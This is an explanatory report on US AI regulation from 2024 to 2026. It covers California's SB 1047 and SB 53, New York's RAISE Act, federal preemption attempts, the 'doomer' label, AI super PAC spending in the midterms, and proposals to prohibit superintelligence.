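The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. To account for better algorithms, it also covered any model trained with enough computing to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold.

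Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. The main examples were helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and doing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could exclude such capabilities certified this to the state under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, it could still train the model, but it had to guard the weights against theft, write a safety protocol, follow official guidance and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It also had to hold off training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

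The developer made these judgements itself, whereas under RAAIA a panel of officials would have made them for any high-concern model. California could only go to court afterwards. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could also order the model fully shut down or, if harm had occurred or was imminent, deleted.

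The new office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certifications, issued safety standards, accredited auditors and charged fees. It would also have advised the governor on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what he could order in response. Unlike the head of RAAIA's agency, the division could not have halted anything on its own authority. But developers that could not rule out hazardous capabilities would have had to follow its guidance.

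The shutdown clause was badly worded. It defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy and derivative of the model on all computers in the control "of a person", and the bill defined "person" to include any individual or company. Read literally, the clause might have required a developer to switch off copies that strangers had downloaded, which is impossible. Wiener said he had always meant only the developer's own copies. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill against several false claims, says that early versions were clear on this point but the April version was not. Wiener amended the clause in June, though Brookings concedes that the new wording could still have confused readers. He fixed the remaining ambiguity in August.

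### Could developers go to jail?

The claim that SB 1047 would put AI developers in prison came from the bill's perjury clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a fairly careful version of the claim in its introduction to a podcast interview, *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, warning that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new office "could land a developer in jail for perjury". Another critical article, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, also mentioned jail but noted that a developer might protect itself by showing it had relied on expert advice.

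The start-up investor Y Combinator went much further, organising a letter from start-ups which claimed that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* described a hypothetical hacker who writes his own malicious code and uses an AI model only to polish a phishing email. The industry group suggested that the model's developer might face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

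Wiener had already answered the prison claim in May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that the bill would not send anyone to prison for training or deploying a model, and that its only criminal penalties were for perjury, "which means intentionally lying to the government". In his 1 July letter to both investors, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and added that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury."

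He was right about Y Combinator's version. Suppose a chief technology officer certifies that her company's tests found no hazardous capability, and a criminal later uses the model for a cyberattack that the tests failed to predict. Her mistake would not be a lie. If she had read a test report that showed the capability and signed anyway, a prosecutor could charge her with perjury, which in California carries up to four years in prison. RAAIA made a knowing false statement a felony with a sentence of 10 to 25 years. The Chamber of Progress's comparison with Ford also fails, because perjury concerns what a developer tells the state, not what a customer does with the product.

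The podcast's version was roughly accurate, although it left out that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate. In a reply on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, and made a better argument. By then the bill required a sworn description of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause and of the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, both of which are estimates about the future. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell clients to list every conceivable disaster, which would make the reports long and uninformative.

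That is a real burden even if no prosecutor ever brings a charge. But the firm also claimed that an executive might face criminal liability for leaving out a dire consequence "regardless of likelihood", and an honest omission is not the knowing lie that perjury requires. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even fewer convictions, because intent is hard to prove, though some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the clause.

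### Who asked for the August amendments?

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024). Opposition grew over the summer. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes letters from Meta, Google, and more than 130 start-up founders together with Y Combinator. Google claimed the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

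Some of the objections were inaccurate. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The bill's April text required them to "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, and only if they wanted the exemption. Others had more substance. Democrats on the US House Science Committee argued in a letter that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse of them. The danger was real for the most capable models, whose safeguards any user could remove.

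The most influential letter came from Anthropic, a leading AI developer that supports some regulation of catastrophic risk. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it would support the bill only if Wiener made a long list of changes. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the duty to have and publish a safety protocol. Under its changes, the state would not prescribe the protocol's contents and would mostly act after a catastrophe, when a poor protocol would count against the developer in court.

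Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. A list by a lawyer for one of the bill's co-sponsors, Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, matches much of Anthropic's letter:

| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold | Wiener abolished the division and moved its main tasks to that agency, but kept and enlarged a supervisory board |
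| Remove criminal penalties and the word "perjury" | Removed; existing law on false documents would apply |
| Greatly narrow enforcement before any harm has occurred | Civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | The bill no longer named deletion or full shutdown as remedies, though a court could still issue an injunction |
| Exempt fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) below $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Exempt below $10 million |
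| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept in some form, according to Brookings |

The bill still required developers to be able to shut down models they controlled. Wiener also dropped the requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe and instead required "reasonable care", a standard familiar from ordinary negligence cases.

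Anthropic was one of several influences on the changes to the bill. Calvin writes that start-ups and larger companies had objected to the pricing rules, and some stakeholders thought the new division would create too much overhead. The cost to the state may also have mattered. The bill was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which considers such costs, and Pluribus News reported that dropping the division would probably make the bill cheaper. But Brookings says Anthropic requested the most important change, the limit on lawsuits before harm was imminent.

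Brookings also thinks that false claims about the bill contributed to some of the amendments, including the removal of "reasonable assurance". If so, exaggeration helped weaken the text. But the four main misrepresentations Brookings identifies all concern SB 1047's own provisions, and none involves confusing the bill with RAAIA or another draft.

The amendments won over some critics but not others. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Anthropic wrote in a later letter that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, although it still disliked parts of the audit rules and the Government Operations Agency's role. The House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the improvements on 19 August but still found "substantial problems". The Assembly then passed the bill 49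 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), and the Senate approved the final version 29 to 9.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people use a system, whether it makes critical decisions and whether it handles sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, and he warned against needlessly holding back an industry in which 32 of the world's 50 leading companies are based in California.

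Newsom's veto message does not mention licences, prison or any advocacy group's draft, and it gives little sign that he worried SB 1047 would lead to something like RAAIA. He complained that the bill covered too few models, called for "severe consequences for bad actors", and wrote that California might need to act alone if Congress did not.

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe Newsom. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous sources from their camp, calls his reasons insincere and blames wealthy investors. It singles out Ron Conway, a friend of Newsom's who reportedly lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021. The donation and the lobbying make this account plausible but do not show why Newsom made his decision, and the post admits to not fully understanding why Conway cared so much. But if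 the supporters are right, the message is a poor guide to Newsom's motives, and the fact that it doesn't mention the drafts is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What the states enacted

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

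SB 53 contains no licence, no power to order an emergency shutdown and no criminal penalty. It forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, as SB 1047 did, but the penalty is a civil fine, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The maximum fine is $1 million. Under the April 2024 version of SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to develop could have brought a penalty of up to $100 million.

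The legislature weakened even this bill considerably. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". The legislature dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. It also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they used internally, though they must send the state confidential summaries.

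New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, as described in Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), would have required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, with maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027. The act does not require a licence, create an emergency shutdown power or impose prison sentences.

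Illinois restored the independent audits that California had cut. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires them annually from 2028. This is stricter than a duty to publish, because an outsider checks whether the company does what it promised. It is still much weaker than a licence, because an annual audit examines a company already at work and does not by itself let an official refuse permission or stop a training run.

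In September 2026 California enacted two bills about AI auditors. AB 1405 began as a bill to enrol them with the state. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, private auditors that the government licenses to assess a developer's risk controls. RAAIA instead required the developer to have a licence. An early version of SB 813 also gave developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved body had certified their systems, which RAAIA did not. Dean Ball proposed a similar bargain in 2025.

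### Did the drafts shape any of these texts?

Wiener filed SB 1047 before RAAIA and the Gladstone plan appeared in March 2024, so neither published text can have been the source of the bill's basic design. They could have influenced the later amendments, but the main amendments made the bill less like them by removing its new agency and its criminal penalty.

Advocacy groups helped write SB 1047. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice and a progressive economic group, and according to Astral Codex Ten, they contributed many of the specifics. The Center for AI Policy was not a co-sponsor. Critics could fairly say that AI safety advocates had shaped the bill, but this does not make it a version of RAAIA.

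The drafts might instead have hurt SB 1047 by making its opponents more suspicious. Chilson tried to use RAAIA this way when he paired the two bills in *Reason*. His article shows only that a critic made the connection, not that a legislator acted on it. A lawmaker citing RAAIA in a vote explanation or interview as a reason to oppose or weaken SB 1047 would be much stronger evidence.

Wiener's open letter of May 2024 comes closest to showing that the drafts played a part. He wrote that he had "personally rejected" several ideas from "major voices in the AI space", namely automatic liability for harm, a state licence before release, and lawsuits by members of the public. RAAIA contained all three. But Wiener named nobody, and "major voices" could just as well include Sam Altman, who had recommended licensing to the U.S. Senate a year earlier. Wiener used licensing proposals as a contrast with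 his own bill, but the letter does not show that he changed any part of the bill because of RAAIA.

He was also replying to rumours that had circulated on social media for several weeks, starting soon after RAAIA's launch. Some people may have confused the two bills, but the rumour about prison could have come from SB 1047 itself, which had a perjury clause.

There is better evidence for other causes than for the drafts. In its July letter, Anthropic blamed the broad opposition "in large part" on provisions outside the safety core, and named the new agency, enforcement before harm, and the pricing and customer-data rules. Anthropic had an interest in removing these provisions, so its account was not neutral. But it wrote to the committee that was about to decide on the bill, asked for specific changes, and got many of them within a month. No comparable evidence connects the drafts to an amendment.

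SB 53 drew on the work of a group of experts on frontier AI that Newsom convened after the veto. The Assembly committee's analysis says that the bill "seeks to implement" the recommendations the group published in June 2025, and Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor, said that the July 2025 amendments drew on the group's work. The finished law also closely resembles Anthropic's proposal of the year before. Companies write and publish their own safety plans, the state punishes dishonesty about them, and most incidents must be reported within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the resemblance alone does not prove that the legislature took these ideas from its letter.

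Similarly, the audits in Illinois's SB 315 did not necessarily come from RAIA, the Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft. RAIA would have required a private audit before the government issued a permit, so someone could present SB 315 as the first half of that scheme. But legislators could also have taken the idea from SB 1047, which included annual third-party audits in 2024, or from Ball, who suggested frontier audits as a possible compromise soon after the veto, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

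## How was the word “doomer” used in the campaign to override state AI laws?

While states were debating laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the White House, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the technology industry were trying to override state AI laws from Washington. They made four attempts between May 2025 and March 2026, but Congress had not passed a preemption law by December 2026. Several leading figures in the campaign called their opponents "doomers". They usually justified the label by pointing to the donors behind AI safety groups rather than to anything the groups had drafted.

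### Four attempts at preemption

The first and broadest attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which the House passed by a single vote on 22 May 2025. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could have kept laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The moratorium would probably have covered rules on political deepfakes and hiring software as well as rules on frontier models.

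In June a bipartisan group of 260 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. Senate Republicans had to turn the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) credits her with the result. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it once the deal collapsed.

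In November House leaders tried to attach a provision overriding state AI laws to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in early December. Neither chamber voted on a text, so it is hard to say which state laws it would have overridden.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, and the order "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law", according to Mondaq's *March 2026*. Under the order, the Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to about $21 billion in leftover broadband money. Two federal regulators were also to consider whether their own rules could displace state ones, according to Mondaq's *White House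 Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation*.

The order named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk. As the March deadline for the Commerce Department's list approached, the task force had not sued anyone.

The White House also pressured legislators directly. In February 2026 it issued a one-page memo against Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required developers of large frontier models to publish plans for public safety and child protection. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) reported that the memo called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal reasons.

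On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal statute. It recommended that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). It also recommended that states not punish developers for what other people do with a model, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. The framework was much narrower than the moratorium, and would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their control over where companies build data centres, and their own purchasing rules.

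But the framework would have overridden the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers of frontier models. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal rule-making body for AI, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*. Neil Chilson, who had attacked RAAIA clause by clause in 2024, welcomed the framework as "serious" and as a way to remove barriers. In the comments Reason quotes, he did not mention RAAIA or any other draft bill.

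### Donors instead of drafts

The most prominent official to use the word "doomer" was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency until early 2026. In November 2025, while House leaders were working on the defence bill, he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces Sacks's evidence to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She had calculated that a few donors in the effective altruism movement had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation, was by far the largest donor. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He concluded that "propaganda money" had reshaped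 the American debate.

Chinese and American opinion could differ for many reasons besides American donations, though the sums are large and it is fair to ask who pays for a movement. If the donations were meant to make Americans fear extinction, they had not worked very well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports a finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who themselves work on AI safety. People ranked existential risk, the donors' main worry, last among their possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

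Weiss-Blatt's argument relates more closely to the drafts than Sacks's does, because her map of the movement covers policy as well as money. It includes hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or even moratoriums on it. Techdirt's *2024* sets out her case and ties the movement to SB 1047.

Others used the label with less support, or for different targets. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a commentary on Sacks's side of the argument, attacked newspapers for employing reporters on fellowships that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump called safety advocates "doomers" who impeded American progress and wanted rules that would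 favour Anthropic. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.)

Anthropic was Sacks's other main target. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". On 27 March 2026, a week after the White House published its framework, he said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

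RAAIA, with its permits for hardware and deployment, is well described as a permissioning regime for chips and models. Sacks could have cited its text, but he attributed the idea to Anthropic, which had asked California to drop the new agency from SB 1047 and had supported SB 53, which contains no permits. His charge became more accurate in June 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing that would let governments block high-risk deployments (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By August Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026).

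None of these attacks cites RAAIA, the Gladstone plan or a plan to prohibit superintelligence. Critics had recent material to use, since the Center for AI Policy had released RAIA, its revised licensing bill, about three weeks before the House passed the moratorium. Lobbyists may have brought it up in private, but a small advocacy group that was running out of money was probably less useful to attack in public than a billionaire donor or a rival company.

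### Patchwork, China and start-ups

Leading the Future, the largest of the pro-industry super PAC networks, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its biggest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. In a launch statement quoted by Fortune (2025), its leaders warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". Their description resembles Sacks's "complex", but they did not name a group, donor or bill in the statement.

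In its other statements, the network mostly made ordinary policy arguments. In November 2025 it attacked the RAISE Act as an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership, according to Newsio (2025). In May 2026 it praised three Democrats it had endorsed for "putting the politics and extremes aside", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. All three had said AI needed regulation.

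The complaint about a patchwork had some basis. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, and a company that sells the same hiring software everywhere may have to satisfy several definitions and deadlines. A single federal standard would solve that problem. The moratorium would also have solved it, but without replacing the state rules.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the argument on behalf of small firms, writing on 18 November 2025 that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer", in a post that Jacobs reproduces in *Trump's executive order seeks to centralize AI regulation at the federal level*. The argument is plausible for a law like Colorado's, which can reach small companies, but it is a poor one against SB 53, whose main duties fall only on very large developers.

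The China argument is harder to test. It justifies overriding the frontier laws only if publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents would slow the leading companies enough to matter, which seems unlikely. The argument is stronger against a licensing scheme that could delay a training run for months, but no state had enacted one.

### Opponents the label did not fit

Sacks's replies to critics suggest who opposed preemption. In *ONE RULEBOOK FOR AI*, he denied that it was an "AI amnesty" and promised that it would neither apply to state laws on child safety nor force communities to host data centres. These were answers to parents and local residents, who could dislike the plan without believing that AI would cause human extinction.

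Many opponents of preemption were Republicans with a long-standing objection to federal power. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, supported a national framework but wanted Congress to write it. He cited states' rights and the Tenth Amendment. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected when the Federal Communications Commission took up preemption. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the executive order.

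In April 2026, advocacy groups on the left wrote to Democrats urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support. Their letter, quoted in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), lists rising costs, harms to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few technology companies, but not extinction.

Some opponents of preemption feared that AI could cause human extinction, so the label "doomer" fit them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on that risk, helped unite the populist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders behind a declaration on AI policy. But the Philadelphia Inquirer notes that these allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

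The people labelled doomers also sometimes disagreed with one another. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development", according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. In primaries in North Carolina and California, safety advocates opposed progressives who cared little about existential risk. Calling them all doomers hid that many objected to AI for reasons unrelated to existential risk, and that some thought the established safety groups were too friendly to the companies.

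### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported on an early advertisement against him.

The network spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower combined total for both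 sides, $21.3 million, which was more than 40 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is poor evidence that Leading the Future's message persuaded voters, since the winner agreed with Bores on the issue and Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Leading the Future could still say that it had beaten a legislator who wrote a state AI law, and other legislators may have taken this as a warning. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

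The victory also lost Leading the Future some of its support. After pressure from OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October the network's only named Democratic funder, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not donate again. Sledge found that by late that month only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

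### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Most of Leading the Future's wins are weak evidence that its views are popular, because it had put much of its money into safe seats.

The network did badly in the contested races. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network's Republican arm also backed two House candidates, in North Carolina and Montana, with more than $500,000 each, and both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect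 of Colorado's AI law, won House seats with Public First's help.

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported similar results from a separate poll. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, although they mostly still voted for Republican candidates.

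Local votes were even more lopsided. The pollster Alex Lundry tracked 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, usually by a wide margin. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) nevertheless thinks this was an election about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see.

A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, only partly supports him. Sixty-five percent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent a broad distrust of AI or its makers, and only 10 percent their utility bills. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers accounted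 for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue was more than a stand-in for party loyalty, though it does not prove that data centres changed anyone's vote.

These polls did not test the word "doomer", so they don't show how many voters had heard it or what they thought of it. If the label was meant to make concern about AI look like a fringe opinion, the results suggest that it failed, because most voters came to share at least some of that concern. The reasons people gave in August were mostly about water, noise, electricity and trust, and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks during the year had given them more reasons for concern, which weakens the reply Sacks might make that the donors' propaganda had worked. In September, Sacks told an interviewer that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), describing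 something much larger than the movement he had attacked a year earlier.

After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate. The 60-vote requirement helps an industry that wants to block new federal rules, but it also makes it harder to override state laws, because that takes an act of Congress too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had worked with Republicans on preemption, was rewriting her FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

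## How did Republicans and Democrats receive proposals to prohibit superintelligence?

In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The call went further than RAAIA, which let developers apply for a permit. But most of the people on the left and right who agreed on a ban had no vote in Congress. When a bill to ban superintelligence reached Congress in September 2026, the lawmakers who spoke in favour of it were progressives, and Trump wanted America to win the race to superintelligence.

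### Plans with numbers in them

Detailed plans for a ban came before the famous call for one. Aguirre (2023), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), proposed hard national and international limits on the computing power anyone could use to train or run a neural network. Security features in the hardware would verify compliance.

His later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, gives an example in which nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 operations or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the second limit equals about 250,000 top AI chips of 2023. A cluster that size would take about 116 days to reach the training limit, so the two limits correspond to roughly the same machine. The US executive branch would first ask companies to stop any larger runs, then introduce licensing within about a year. It would also warn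 other countries that it might lift its own pause if they refused to join.

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI's staff published in 2024, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, based on the assumption that it threatens human extinction. Countries would coordinate the response instead of one country imposing it. The plan combines bans, for example on AI that improves other AI at machine speed, with licences for large training runs.

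The strictest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft's argument does not require readers to share this belief. It cites the view of many experts that the chance of extinction from AI is around 10 percent, and raises the question of what governments should do about even that level of risk.

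Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training AI with more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. Owners of more than 16 top AI chips in one cluster would have to keep them in monitored facilities. This rule supports the training limit because someone cheating with 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Better algorithms could shorten that time, so the agreement would also restrict some research.

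All these proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre's example ceiling is a thousand times higher than the institute's. At 2023 prices, a company could spend about $1 billion on a single training run under Aguirre's ceiling and about $1 million under the institute's. Two people who both favour "a ban on superintelligence" might therefore disagree about whether to restrict nearly every existing AI company.

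### Thirty words

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence avoided that disagreement by leaving out the numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October 2025. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in".

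The full demand contains no compute threshold, penalty or regulator, and it leaves open who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or the public had agreed.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signers on the right. Besides Rice, the former officials included Mike Mullen, once chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and five Nobel laureates also signed. (The article discloses that FLI donates to Transformer's publisher.) The Statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

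CyberScoop summarised the reasons in the accompanying letter as unemployment from automation, the loss of human control and dignity, risks to national security, and possible existential harm. A trade unionist, a priest and a retired admiral could each find a reason there, but the signatures do not record whether dignity persuaded Benanti or security persuaded Mullen. Some signers did not like the wording. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have written a different statement but signed to avoid quarrelling over small differences, and Mowshowitz took the same view.

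Members of Congress were much less prominent. Joe Crowley, a Democrat whose name appeared near the top, had left the House years earlier. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was still serving, but his cautious comment that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger" of superintelligence did not commit him to voting for a ban. Bannon and Beck had large audiences but held no office. The Statement is good evidence that prominent people on both sides would put their names to a ban, but it does little to show how Republicans or Democrats in Congress would vote.

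### What the polls asked

FLI released the Statement with its own survey of about 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent either wanted to wait until superhuman AI is safe before developing it or never wanted it built, according to Particle.news' *Hundreds Sign Cross-Spectrum Call to Prohibit Superintelligent AI Development*.

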